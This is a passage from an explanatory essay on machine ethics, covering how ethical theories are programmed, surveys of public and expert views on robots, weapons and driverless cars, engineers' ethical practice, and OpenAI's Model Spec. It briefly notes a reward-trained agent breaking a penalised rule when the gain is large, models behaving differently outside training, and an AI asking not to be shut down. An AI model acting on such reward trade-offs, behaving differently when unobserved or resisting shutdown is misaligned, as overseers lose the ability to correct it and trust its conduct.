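The groups' names are also imperfect summaries. Martinho and colleagues call the second group's view "safe and sufficient", but this group gave −2 to the statement that safety features, codes of conduct and similar limits are sufficient to stop machines hurting people. Q-methodology is designed to find which opinions exist, so the sizes of the groups don't show how common each view is.

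### The theories in the software

A programmer who wants a machine to act ethically must give it something definite to follow. Tolmeijer and colleagues classified the theories in 49 papers on machine ethics. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, did the same for more recent papers on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The table shows how many times each approach appears.

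| Approach | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Vishwanath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 15 | 12 |
| Consequentialism | 9 | 11 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 | 4 |
| Case-by-case judgement (particularism) | 2 | – |
| A combination of approaches | 12 | – |
| Values taken from human experts | – | 13 |
| Left to the user to choose | 4 | – |
| Unclear or unspecified | 8 | 5 |

Many of these systems are prototypes or detailed designs, and few of the papers in the older survey came with code. In seven of that survey's 12 combinations, one theory ranked above another, and in six of those, rules came first.

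Rules and calculations of harm are popular partly because they are easy to program. A robot can follow a rule by checking each possible action against a list of forbidden ones. It can minimise harm by working out the expected harm of each action, as in the warehouse example, and choosing the action with the least. It is harder to decide what to put on the list or how severe each injury is.

Character is harder to program because a programmer has nothing obvious to check or add up. A programmer can stop a care robot from saying anything false, but an honest nurse also notices when a true answer will mislead a patient. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that a single action cannot show that a person is virtuous, because the person's reasons matter too. A machine could imitate a virtuous person, but someone would have to choose whom it imitates.

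*Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) suggests giving a learning system initial tendencies that steer it towards stable, beneficial traits, but *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) finds that practical versions of virtue ethics are still at an early stage.

Matching behaviour to an ethical theory is as hard for software as it is for people. Two of the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed use a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which it is unethical to eat the ghosts. Suppose eating a ghost earns 10 points and the programmer adds a penalty of 12. The software loses 2 points by eating one, so it learns not to. If eating a ghost earns 15 points instead, the software gains 3 and eats it.

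The programmer meant to write a rule, but the software will break it if the gain is large enough. Vishwanath and colleagues would count this system as deontological because it contains a norm, though a strict deontologist would have made eating ghosts impossible. They also classified a paper as consequentialist if it did not mention rules or norms, so some of the 11 may have been counted only for that reason.

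The ethical theory a system follows doesn't reveal what its programmers believe. In 2004 the Andersons and a colleague described two programs in one paper. Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, added up pleasure and displeasure, and W.D., named after W.D. Ross, weighed duties. The researchers can't have thought both theories were the whole truth about ethics, and presumably wanted to see what each could do.

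### Predicting what the public accepts

People's opinions can be predictable even if they don't follow a theory. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 American adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each person considered 12 of them and ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7. Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, averaging 1.31.

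The five perceptions together predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. The researchers tested this by predicting each use's average rating from a formula based on the other 99 uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent, so people were not just weighing good consequences against bad ones. The table shows how much the predicted rating would change if everyone, rather than no one, ticked a given perception.

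| Perception | Personal uses | Organisations' uses | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.90 | 5.92 | 6.44 |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 | −2.01 |
| Beneficial | 2.72 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 | −2.73 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 | −0.99 | −0.81 |

If the share of people who thought an organisation's use of AI was unnatural rose by 20 percentage points, the predicted rating of that use would fall by about half a point (2.62 × 0.20 ≈ 0.52). Benefit was the strongest predictor of ratings for personal uses, but its effect on ratings of organisations' uses could be due to chance. Reduced accountability had a clear effect only on ratings of organisations' uses.

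Consequentialists care about risk and benefit, and deontologists object to dishonesty because it violates a duty. Unnaturalness does not fit easily into either theory, yet it was among the strongest predictors. A company that showed its care robot to be safe, useful and honest might still meet resistance from people who found it unnatural.

The figure of 91.4 per cent is high partly because it applies to averages over many people, which are much easier to predict than one person's opinion. The same people also ticked the perceptions and rated acceptability, so some may have called a use risky because they already disliked it. To guard against this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five perceptions then predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is still a lot.

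The formula is less accurate for an organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing. Participants gave this an average rating of 5.24. Of those who considered this case, 29 per cent called the shutdown risky, 39 per cent beneficial, 17 per cent dishonest and 38 per cent unnatural, and 24 per cent thought it reduced accountability. From these shares, the formula predicts a rating of about 4.3, almost a point too low. Perhaps participants did not believe the AI, or thought that an owner may switch off a machine even if it asks to stay on, a reason that was not among the five boxes they could tick.

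## How much do the answers depend on who is asked and how?

The wording of a question can affect answers about machines more than whether the respondent is an engineer. In the 2007 survey on military robots, 31 per cent of roboticists and 25 per cent of the public accepted an autonomous robot. In a Canadian survey of academics and members of the public that began in 2009, only 9 per cent said yes when asked whether anyone should develop an armed autonomous aircraft. The wording is a likelier explanation for the lower figure than a change in opinion over two years, because the Canadian question left out the 2007 survey's condition that the killing be within the laws of war.

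### Nine questions about robots

*Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2011) reports the answers of about 300 people to the Canadian study, the Robot Ethics Survey. Participants read a short description of each robot, answered yes, no or neutral, and had to give a reason, either by writing their own or by voting for one that an earlier participant had written. The table gives the percentages.

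| Question, shortened | Yes | No | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm remote-controlled Predator aircraft in combat? | 35 | 53 | 12 |
| Develop fully autonomous armed Predators? | 9 | 81 | 10 |
| Let robots replace humans in some physical care of the old? | 66 | 7 | 26 |
| Use a robot animal as therapy for children and the old? | 79 | 8 | 13 |
| Make care robots look human? | 39 | 29 | 32 |
| Use robots to watch over the old? | 45 | 15 | 40 |
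| Should a driverless train switch tracks, killing one to save five? | 34 | 22 | 44 |
| Use remote-controlled animals in place of robots? | 28 | 61 | 11 |
| Use robots to clear mines if this destroys them? | 94 | 1 | 5 |

The most popular reason for arming the remote-controlled aircraft was that a human would still make the decisions. Opponents of the autonomous version mostly argued that nobody could hold a machine responsible, that it would be unreliable, or that only humans should make life-and-death decisions.

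The survey question closest to self-termination was about people using a robot that would be destroyed clearing mines, not about a robot choosing to destroy itself. Most respondents saw no problem because robots don't suffer. One of the few objections was that robots are expensive.

To compare experts with laypeople, Moon and colleagues ran the survey in three separate groups, one containing only experts, one mixed and one meant for laypeople. They found no distinct differences between the groups. In each, about half the participants voted for the same kind of reason against the autonomous aircraft, that a human should decide or that a machine cannot answer for its mistakes (29 of 53 in the expert group, 57 of 115 in the mixed group and 54 of 99 in the lay group). Since the groups could not see one another's reasons, this agreement is fairly good evidence that experts and laypeople shared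 the objection.

But eight of the experts stayed neutral because they did not know how the aircraft would choose its targets, a reason nobody in the other groups gave. One might expect this answer from an engineer, but the experts also included philosophers. The percentages in the table combine all three groups, so they do not show what roboticists alone thought.

### A train that should have stopped

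The driverless train divided people more evenly than any other question except the one about human-looking robots. *Surprising judgments about robot drivers* (Danielson, 2015) added answers from more groups, mostly university students, bringing the total to 826 participants. About 37 per cent wanted the train to switch tracks, 26 per cent did not, and 37 per cent were neutral. In an earlier study of the same dilemma with a human at the switch, 90 per cent favoured switching.

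This comparison exaggerates the effect of the robot. Respondents in the earlier study judged whether switching was permissible, while Danielson's judged whether the robot should switch and could choose a neutral answer. Among Danielson's respondents who said yes or no, 59 per cent wanted the train to switch (37 ÷ 63). That is still well below 90 per cent, but the difference in wording could explain some of the remaining gap.

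The reasons participants gave suggest that many of them were not choosing between one death and five. Some insisted that the train should stop, although the story ruled this out. In one early group, 30 of 118 people voted for the view that "any competent engineer" would design a train that could stop in an emergency. Danielson labels this group "Experts", but it appears to be the one that Moon and colleagues describe as mixed, so this reason may not have come from engineers.

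Others blamed the people on the track. In a class of 90 students, about 34 votes went to the reason that the five "deserved to die for walking on the track". An experimenter would count this as a deontological answer, but it is more about punishment than a duty not to kill.

Danielson then looked at a survey in which 73 people recruited online considered a human bystander at the switch. Nearly half voted for a reason in which the bystander shouts a warning to the person on the side track, so people also try to escape the dilemma when no robot is involved. But nobody blamed the victims, and Danielson suspects that putting a machine in control leads people to look for a human to blame. Danielson acknowledges that the evidence is tentative because the two surveys had different participants and surrounding questions.

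When Danielson presented these results at a conference, software engineers in the audience suggested adding an engineer whom people could hold responsible. Danielson wrote a new question about a driverless car that accidentally kills a child, and 92 students in five classes answered it. The most popular reasons blamed the child's parents, although one also mentioned the car's maker. Danielson writes that most participants found some human to blame, but only 38 of the 92 answered that somebody was responsible.

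The answers also show that the students probably influenced each other, which is the main weakness of letting people see one another's reasons. In one class all 21 students said yes, and in another all 20 said no. If each student had answered independently, with a 41 per cent chance of saying yes (38 ÷ 92), the chance of 21 yeses in a particular class would have been less than one in 100 million. If everyone had copied the first person in their class to answer, the 92 students in five classes would have given only five independent opinions.

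Seeing other people's reasons may still produce better answers, because participants can learn of arguments they had missed. Researchers could get both benefits by recording each participant's private answer, then showing them the others' reasons and asking again.

### Time limits and virtual reality

Many answers were also neutral in a survey about cars. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) showed 406 people recruited online eight pictures of an autonomous car about to hit pedestrians. Participants could choose for the car to swerve, which would endanger its passengers, or to continue, or they could say that they had no preference. They chose to swerve in 62.5 per cent of cases and to continue in 18.6 per cent, and had no preference in 18.9 per cent. Without the third option, they would have had to choose one of the other two in those cases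 as well.

Half the participants had only 15 seconds to answer each question. They chose to swerve in 64.4 per cent of cases, compared with 60.8 per cent for those with unlimited time. Tolmeijer and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.047) and consider it evidence that people's instinct is to swerve. But the difference is under four percentage points, and they excluded about 6 per cent of the timed group's answers because time ran out. Slow responders may have been less likely to choose swerving, which could explain the difference.

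The details of the crash mattered much more. Participants chose to swerve 81 per cent of the time when there were three pedestrians and one passenger and the car had a red light, but 46 per cent of the time when there was one pedestrian and three passengers and the car had a green light.

The viewpoint shown in the picture, whether a passenger's, a pedestrian's or an observer's, made no reliable difference to people's answers. An earlier virtual reality experiment had found that viewpoint did matter. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that pictures may not reveal what people would prefer in a more realistic setting, and that picture-based surveys therefore have limited value.

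A more direct test gives less reason to worry. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) had participants drive towards two obstacles, usually people of different ages and sexes, and choose which to spare. In the first study, 85 participants, mostly students, saw both a realistic street and a plain background with words such as "elderly". About half wore virtual-reality headsets and had roughly four seconds to choose, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit.

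The method made no clear difference overall. Participants in every condition spared children about 90 per cent of the time and elderly people about 10 per cent. However, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the headset on how people weighed age.

In the second study, 93 people used headsets, and each had to make some of their choices in less than two seconds. The time pressure weakened their preference for sparing children and against sparing the elderly. Sütfeld and colleagues measured preferences in log-odds, a scale on which each extra point multiplies the odds of being spared by about 2.7. Being a child gave an overall advantage of 8.1 points, and severe time pressure reduced it by 3.0. People may care less about age when they act on instinct, or they may just have pressed the wrong button or mistaken an adult for a child.

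Participants in the second study were also more likely to spare elderly people when the scenes were realistic. Perhaps the word "elderly" makes readers think only of age, while seeing a figure on the road also reminds them that it represents a person. But some participants reported taking longer to tell the elderly figures from the younger adults.

These studies suggest that researchers can interview engineers about crashes using only a sheet of paper. The choice of which answers to allow matters more than the medium.

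### Describing the robot

People's opinions of a machine can depend on what they hear about it first. Tolmeijer and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to use an autonomous car. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.56 after neutral descriptions of the car's abilities, 0.43 after descriptions that emphasised crashes, and 0.69 after descriptions that emphasised benefits and compared the car's record with that of human drivers. The researchers call this a framing effect, but the descriptions contained different facts, and it is reasonable to think better of a car after learning that people crash more often. Everybody read the descriptions in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of each one from that of the descriptions before it.

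In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) tested whether a robot's account of its own principles changes how people judge it. They first asked 348 Americans to explain the behaviour of a robot or a human, and sorted the explanations into five rules: help yourself, help others, be logical, do what is good and do what is normal. In the next study, 410 people watched a video of a humanoid robot called Ray, which stated one of these rules as its own. Ray then described seven morally ambiguous actions, such as harming someone to protect friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how good each action was and how responsible Ray was for it. They also rated how much they trusted Ray.

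The rule had no reliable overall effect on any of these judgements. The one exception among the seven actions was harming someone to protect friends, which had an average goodness rating of 3.30 if Ray had promised to help others and 4.30 if it had promised to be logical. The researchers repeated the study with 76 students who met Ray in person, and this action was again rated lowest after the promise to help others (3.36, against 4.14 for logic). Chance could easily explain the second gap, and Banks and Koban put little weight on either. But people may well judge a robot more severely for hurting someone after it has presented itself as helpful, and makers of care robots might want to test this.

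Many participants in the experiment did not take in the rule. Only 66 per cent of those who watched the videos, and 51 per cent of those who met Ray, could pick out the rule it had stated. A clearer explanation might have had a larger effect.

How a machine's job is described can matter more than its stated principles. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people considered using an AI either to make moral decisions or to ensure compliance with moral rules. The average preference for the AI was 34.5 for decisions and 46.9 for compliance, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants were more likely to mention an AI's lack of ulterior motives when its job was compliance. An engineer who calls a product a "decision-maker" may therefore meet more resistance than one who says it "applies the hospital's rules", even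 if the software is the same.

### Loaded questions about weapons

Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, argue that polls about robotic weapons often measure opinions about something else. If a poll asked whether a government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism, people who had never heard of them could still say yes because they oppose terrorism. The Washington Post reported a 2012 American poll about using drones against terrorist suspects under the headline "The American Public Loves Drones", but respondents may mainly have approved of killing the suspects.

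Emotional words could make this worse. In one experiment that Millar and Moon describe, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager recommended harsher punishment for somebody else's negligence. They fear that mentioning terrorists or danger to a country's own soldiers could make respondents angry and more willing to approve of any weapon. Describing a robot as a guardian or protector might also make people sympathise with it. In another experiment, participants hesitated longer before smashing a small robot with a mallet if they had heard a story that gave it a name and a personality.

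This is a reasonable worry, but none of these experiments involved weapons polls. In the most direct test, in 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter randomly gave some Americans a survey about "lethal robots" and a campaign against "killer robots", and gave others one about "robotic weapons" and a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". The wording made no difference to the results. Perhaps weapons that choose whom to kill sound alarming whatever people call them.

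The order of questions may also matter. Moshkina and Arkin always asked about a human soldier, then a robot under a soldier's control, and then an autonomous robot. Millar and Moon suspect that this made people imagine the autonomous robot as a soldier. The order could equally have drawn attention to the missing human and made people less accepting. The Robot Ethics Survey, which Moon also worked on, had a fixed order too. Millar and Moon acknowledge that its description of the remote-controlled aircraft mentioned sparing pilots from danger, which may have favoured that version.

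Researchers disagree about whether a survey question about autonomous weapons should mention a particular use. The political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks that if it doesn't, people will imagine the robots in the *Terminator* films. Carpenter replies that Horowitz's examples covered only the advantages of autonomous weapons, such as protecting American personnel. Millar and Moon prefer a general question with a neutral definition. But respondents may then imagine different weapons, so someone who answers "no" could be thinking of a robot soldier in a city while someone who answers "yes" is thinking of a gun that shoots down missiles at sea.

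A good survey could begin by defining an autonomous weapon in plain terms and asking whether anyone should develop one. It would then describe a particular task, such as defending a ship, and randomly tell half the respondents that the weapon is remote-controlled and half that it is autonomous. If 70 per cent accepted the first and 50 per cent the second, feelings about defending ships could not explain the 20-point gap, because both groups read about the same task. Millar and Moon doubt that pairing technologies in this way would work, since respondents might think only about the task. That could hide a real difference, but with random assignment it would be unlikely to create a false one. The researcher should also vary the order of later questions, describe risks as well as benefits, and let people explain their answers.

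### Which people give different answers?

Several studies have compared engineers or researchers with other groups. Moshkina and Arkin compared their four groups only informally, because their statistical analysis covered just the roboticists. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues on conscious AI offers a better comparison, because AI researchers and the public answered the same questions in the same month and the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers were more reluctant than the public to give conscious AI "computing rights", a difference that only narrowly remained statistically significant after this correction (p = 0.048). The two groups gave similar answers on whether such systems should be accountable for their actions. But these questions were about how people should treat conscious machines, not about when a machine may cause harm.

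Experts and laypeople gave similar reasons in the Robot Ethics Survey, and knowledge of AI made no clear difference in Chen and Xie's study of the mine train. But neither study separated people who build machines from people who only know about them.

**Gender.** The clearest evidence comes from the public and is mixed. Tolmeijer and colleagues found almost no difference between men and women in how often they wanted the car to swerve. Sütfeld and colleagues found that male and female students favoured female victims to a similar degree, but in the Moral Machine women favoured them much more strongly than men did. Comparing male and female engineers is difficult because the samples are small. If a fifth of 46 experts were women, for example, the comparison would depend on nine people.

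**Country.** The Moral Machine and the experiment about General Smith both found differences between countries, but they studied the public, not designers and engineers. The Basel researchers interviewed vehicle experts from several countries, but too few from most of them for a useful comparison. The Robot Ethics Survey was in English, and most participants came from Canada and the United States. Engineers in different countries may have more training in common than the public does, which could make national differences smaller among engineers, but the differences could also persist.

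**Political outlook.** The evidence on political outlook is particularly weak, even for the public. Banks and Koban recruited similar numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives for their video study, but only to balance the sample, not to compare their answers. In the study with students, Ray freed a child from a bully and trapped the bully instead. Participants held Ray less responsible for this if Ray had promised to do what was normal. Banks and Koban suggest that the individualism of West Texas, where the students lived, may explain this result. They did not test that explanation, and they made so many comparisons that the result may be a coincidence.

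### Comparing engineers with the public

Differences between separate surveys may not reflect differences between engineers and everyone else. About 74 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed in 2019 opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while 48 per cent of Americans in a 2025 Gallup poll opposed developing AI weapons. The surveys were six years apart and their questions were worded differently, so the 26-point gap does not establish that researchers are much more opposed than the public.

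Comparing the researchers with the American public shows very little. "AI weapons" could include a missile that a soldier aims with the help of software, which many researchers might accept. The researchers also judged whether other researchers should do the work, not whether their country should have the weapon. The surveys were six years apart, and AI advanced and several wars occurred in between. The researchers had also presented papers at academic conferences and worked in many countries, so they differ from the American public in much more than their occupation.

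A survey that asked engineers and the public the same questions on the same day could still mislead if the two groups differed politically. Suppose 80 per cent of liberals and 40 per cent of conservatives oppose a weapon, whatever their job. If 70 per cent of engineers are liberal and the rest conservative, 68 per cent of engineers will oppose it (0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 40). If 40 per cent of the public is liberal, 56 per cent of the public will oppose it (0.40 × 80 + 0.60 × 40). The 12-point gap comes from the groups' politics rather than their work.

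Researchers could allow for this by comparing engineers with members of the public of similar age, gender, country, education and politics. They would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent. Moshkina and Arkin had 234 roboticists, and the survey about Pentagon projects had 160 AI professionals.

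## Do designers' judgements shape what is built, and should they?

Designers' judgements do shape machines, but an engineer's opinion may not affect the finished product, and acting on it often takes a manager's approval. Many of the Basel vehicle experts did not want the power to make these design decisions, and philosophers disagree about who should have it instead.

### What engineering students object to

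In *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, Oostveen and Eimontaite (2026) surveyed 98 master's students in robotics and applied AI at Cranfield University in Britain between 2023 and 2025. Of the students they invited, 61 per cent took part. The average age was 29 and some students already had jobs in industry, so this group is closer to working engineers than most student samples are.

Of the students, 82.2 per cent said they knew the most pressing ethical issues in the technologies that interested them. Fewer (39.8 per cent) had a moral objection to some technology in robotics or AI, while 30.6 per cent had none and the rest did not know or had no opinion. The most prominent objection was to machines that make serious decisions without human oversight, especially in war, criminal justice and health care. Students also objected to surveillance, to products that manipulate people's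 emotions for money (one student cited an "AI Girlfriend"), to the replacement of human workers, and to AI that surpasses human intelligence.

The students had to think of these examples themselves. Some of the 30.6 per cent may accept autonomous weapons, but others may not have thought of them. A list of technologies would probably have produced more objections.

Few students had much formal training in ethics. Only 34 per cent had read a professional code of ethics for engineers, and 41 per cent had never taken a course on the subject. They more often learned about ethics from the news and from talking to fellow students or colleagues. Yet 79.3 per cent believed they would always follow the relevant code. One explained, "I'll get sued otherwise". If the same students answered both questions, at least 45 per cent (79.3 − 34) expected to follow a code they had not read.

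Only 48.3 per cent thought that practising engineers could realistically be expected to follow their code at all times. Oostveen and Eimontaite see this as a sign that students think better of themselves than of other engineers. They may be right, but the two answers are compatible. If every engineer had an 80 per cent chance of always following the code, each could reasonably predict that they would, but expecting all of them to do so would be unrealistic.

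### Judging and acting

Sixty per cent of the students said they would definitely speak out about an ethical problem in a technology they were developing, and another 31.6 per cent said they probably would. But an engineer who thinks a product is wrong may still keep building it because of a deadline, a mortgage or a manager who won't listen. Researchers often call this the gap between principles and practice.

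For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 people who work in software, including developers, testers and project managers. Of the 181 who answered the question, 37.6 per cent said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The survey did not establish how many of them refused.

Of the 123 participants who had noticed ethical issues in their employer's software, about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19 per cent said they rarely or never gave senior colleagues their opinion. Among those who answered a question about the results of speaking up, 27 per cent said it rarely or never influenced the final product.

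About 81 per cent of these participants spoke up more than rarely, not far below the 92 per cent of Cranfield students who expected to. The groups are very different, but the comparison gives little reason to think the students' expectations were unrealistic. Olson and colleagues emphasise the people who felt powerless, although most participants reported at least some influence. Business pressure did seem to matter. Of the 22 people whose teams gave most weight to deadlines, 14 said this interfered with handling ethical issues.

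These results concern software in general. Participants mentioned privacy most often, followed by access for disabled users. An engineer may find it easier to point out a missing screen-reader label than to stop a weapons project. The results also rely on participants' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may remember speaking up more often than they did.

Research on AI practitioners has found a similar gap. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) tested a tool meant to help practitioners discuss ethics, and reports that they acknowledged its importance but did not consider it in their work. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), many practitioners felt highly responsible for the ethical implications of their software, but around 30 per cent never worked with experts from fields such as ethics, sociology or law.

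*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) offers an explanation other than lack of courage. It argues that the main cause is the way organisations divide up knowledge. Suppose one team knows that a robot's camera often misses people in dark clothes, and another knows that a customer plans to use the robot at night. Both teams could be conscientious and still not realise that the robot is dangerous. This explanation is plausible for large companies, but it doesn't cover the people in the survey by Olson and colleagues who recognised a problem and could not get anyone to fix it.

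A better test would compare what engineers say with what they do. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) did something similar with computer science students in Canada and the United States, comparing each student's ethical concerns, such as military uses of their work, with the companies they had applied to. The researchers then asked whether knowing about a conflict changed the student's opinion of applying. Researchers could do the same with engineers and the projects they accept.

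### How a judgement reaches a machine

Even with management's full support, an engineer has to turn a judgement into something a machine can use. Suppose an engineer named Ines thinks a delivery robot should never run into a person lying on the pavement. She first writes a requirement that the robot stop at least one metre from any person, whatever their posture.

Next, Ines must decide how likely the robot's software must think it is that an object ahead is a person before the robot brakes. If she chooses 10 per cent, the robot will brake even when there is a nine in ten chance that the object is only a bin bag. She is then in effect treating a collision as nine times as bad as a needless stop (0.90 ÷ 0.10). If she thinks a collision is 99 times as bad, the robot should brake at 1 per cent (0.99 ÷ 0.01). An engineer who picks 10 per cent because it seems cautious may therefore have made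 a moral judgement that she would reject if she saw it written down.

The estimate comes from training data. If few of the photographs show people lying down, the software may give a person on the ground a probability of only 0.5 per cent, and the robot will not brake at either threshold. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes a fatal case of such a gap, in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. The software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "person" and "other object", and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. Nothing in this account suggests that anybody had decided such pedestrians mattered less.

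Tests can reveal these mistakes, but only if someone thinks to include the right cases and runs enough trials. If the robot passes all 1,000 trials with people lying down, it could still plausibly fail in as many as 3 of every 1,000 such encounters. A company whose robots met 10,000 such people a year could then expect up to 30 collisions. Someone must decide whether that is safe enough for release, and the decision may not be Ines's to make.

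Sometimes no designer makes the judgement. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that AI agents that write software also make ethical choices that look like technical details. For example, an agent that adds a feature decides how long the feature keeps users' data. If a company let such an agent choose Ines's threshold, the robot would follow a moral judgement that no engineer had considered.

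### OpenAI's written rules

Some AI companies publish their judgements about how a model should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has done so since 2024 in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company may propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from departments including research, safety, law and communications review it. The Spec is therefore evidence of what the company agreed to rather than what its engineers privately believe. In March 2026, one of the Spec's stated goals was to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which is a commercial and political aim as well as a moral one.

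At that time the Spec distinguished hard rules from defaults. Neither users nor developers who built products on the model could override a hard rule, such as the one against helping somebody make a bomb, but they could override a default. For example, a user could ask the model to insult them.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model instead stresses that the user needs to justify the business ethically. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for restraint, but the company cannot avoid moral judgements altogether. It has judged that a user's freedom to start a legal business matters more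 here than the harm smoking causes, and someone who runs a cancer charity might disagree.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports that the revision also added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

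OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions run out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, doubts that the new examples will help much with this, because many of them have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A rule to minimise harm and respect human agency does not settle what a model should do when the two conflict, as they do with Emma and her drink.

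Writing a rule down also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of its Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. After the October revision, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

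A published judgement has a clear advantage over an unwritten one like Ines's threshold, because when a model does something objectionable, outsiders can tell whether its designers intended it and can argue with them if they did.

### Whose judgement should count?

The best argument for letting designers decide is that they understand the machine and will have to answer for it. An engineer may know that swerving at high speed would make a car roll over, which rules out one of the two options in a survey. It would also be unfair to blame engineers for a rule that the public forced on them against their advice.

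But someone can know how a car behaves without knowing how to weigh a passenger's life against a pedestrian's. A surgeon understands an operation far better than the patient does and still needs the patient's consent. Designers' values may also differ from the public's. Olson and colleagues cite research in which AI practitioners valued responsible AI less than the general public did. As for blame, society could decide what a car should aim for and leave engineers free to refuse any design they consider unsafe.

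One argument for giving the public a say is that it bears the risk. A pedestrian never agreed to the software in a passing car and cannot avoid the risk by not buying one. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, add that in a democracy the legitimacy of a policy depends on whether the public helped to shape it. They warn that ignoring the public would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few", because experts have no agreed moral theory to offer instead and philosophers' intuitions, like other people's, change with the wording of a question.

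Letting the public decide is risky because people may be prejudiced. Savulescu and colleagues note that some people in trolley studies favour victims of particular races or social classes, and no car should do so, however popular the idea is. People also want different things as citizens and as customers. In one set of surveys, 76 per cent of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it would protect them and their families, and at 19 if it would sacrifice them. These are good reasons to limit what a majority can decide, as constitutions do, but not to exclude the public altogether.

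Others deny that anyone's opinions can settle the matter. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine experiment "useless" and thought it outrageous to let preferences decide who should live. Shortly after the experiment appeared, some of its researchers proposed combining people's answers to automate ethical decisions. LaCroix replies that survey data cannot stand in for moral facts. LaCroix also objects to using moral dilemmas as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing how well programs perform, because a test based on people's answers would measure only how closely a program agrees with the average person.

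To illustrate this objection, suppose 70 per cent of respondents would save a rich pedestrian over a poor one. A car that always saved the rich pedestrian would agree with 70 per cent of the answers, while a car that chose at random would agree with only 50 per cent. The benchmark would therefore rank the car that favours the rich above the fairer car that chooses at random.

Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories depend at least partly on intuitions about particular cases, so anyone who rejects all intuitions will have little left with which to choose a theory. A widely shared intuition can be evidence about what is right, but it isn't proof, and it stops counting as evidence if it turns out to come from prejudice. Harris's view also leaves a practical problem, because the engineer still has to program the car. If the experts disagree, a fair procedure for choosing a rule may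 be the best option, even though it could produce the wrong one.

### Revising public opinion

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure called collective reflective equilibrium. It adapts reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls described. In Rawls's method, a person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revises both until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public, and the aim is a policy, not a complete moral theory.

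Researchers first collect people's opinions, then "launder" them by discarding any that depend on the wording or order of the questions, a passing mood or an unrepresentative sample. Where possible, they also check whether people act on their stated preferences. Next, a group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public compares the remaining opinions with the leading moral theories. Citizens' juries can discuss the issue beforehand. An opinion gains weight if several theories support it, and the group rejects it if most do not support it, however popular it is. The resulting policy then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

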